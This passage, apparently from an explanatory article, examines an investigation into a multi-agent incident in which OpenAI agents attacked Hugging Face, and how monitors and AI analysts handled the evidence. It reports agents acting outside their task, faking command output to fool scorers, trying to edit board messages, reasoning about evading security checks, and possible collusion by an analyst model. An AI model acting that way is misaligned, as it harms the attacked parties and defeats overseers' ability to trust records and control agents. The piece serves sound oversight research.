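The claim is plausible because many agents stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor didn't have to guess what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI describes these improvements in connection with its retrospective reviews and doesn't specify whether the deployed monitor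 includes them. If it does, the test shows that the monitor can recognise an incident its developers have studied, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. Its reviews covered millions of model runs, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would raise thousands of false alarms. A better test would mix ordinary runs with incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen.

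The agents' reasoning was useful partly because they didn't try to disguise it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. They did, however, put a lot of effort into faking their record of actions to fool the scorer. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7 percent, contained fake command output. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more careful fakes would be harder to notice.

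OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fake output in the investigators' transcripts, unless the monitors use a record separate from those transcripts. A monitor, like an arbiter, needs records that the agents can't change.

Chains of thought may become less informative if developers train against them. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. A developer that trains a model using alarms from a chain-of-thought monitor therefore risks losing the evidence the monitor relies on.

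### What investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues had far more evidence than a live monitor usually would. They matched the actions in about 1,300 transcripts with entries on the board to establish who wrote a message, who read it and how the readers responded. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so they had to estimate the times.

The transcripts covered nearly all the agents that mattered on the board. Most had small gaps, often because an agent's virtual computer had reset, and some ended early. The investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90 percent of the activity. Agents also passed some files through outside services. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed but can't rule out that one did.

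This record is good enough to describe how the agents organised themselves, but less reliable for showing that something didn't happen. For example, searches of the transcripts found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and much more reasoning about avoiding automated security checks. A few serious attempts to deceive people could still be in activity missing from the record or in passages the searches overlooked.

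The investigators relied on AI analysts, which makes such conclusions less certain. The analysts used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over 1,000 pages. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complains that the analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident or "really hard to understand". He and his colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

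Fortune sees this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models. The comparison has limits, because the analysts had to explain several days of activity by about 1,200 agents, which is harder than deciding whether one run looks suspicious enough to call a person. A monitor can make that decision correctly even if it explains it poorly, but a confusing explanation is a problem for someone who has 30 minutes to decide whether to stop a test.

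An AI analyst might also be dishonest. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators worried that reading about cooperating agents could make it more likely to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. A federation's operator could reduce this risk by running the analyst on a different model from its agents. The operator could also hide some known cases of collusion among the transcripts and count how many the analyst reports.
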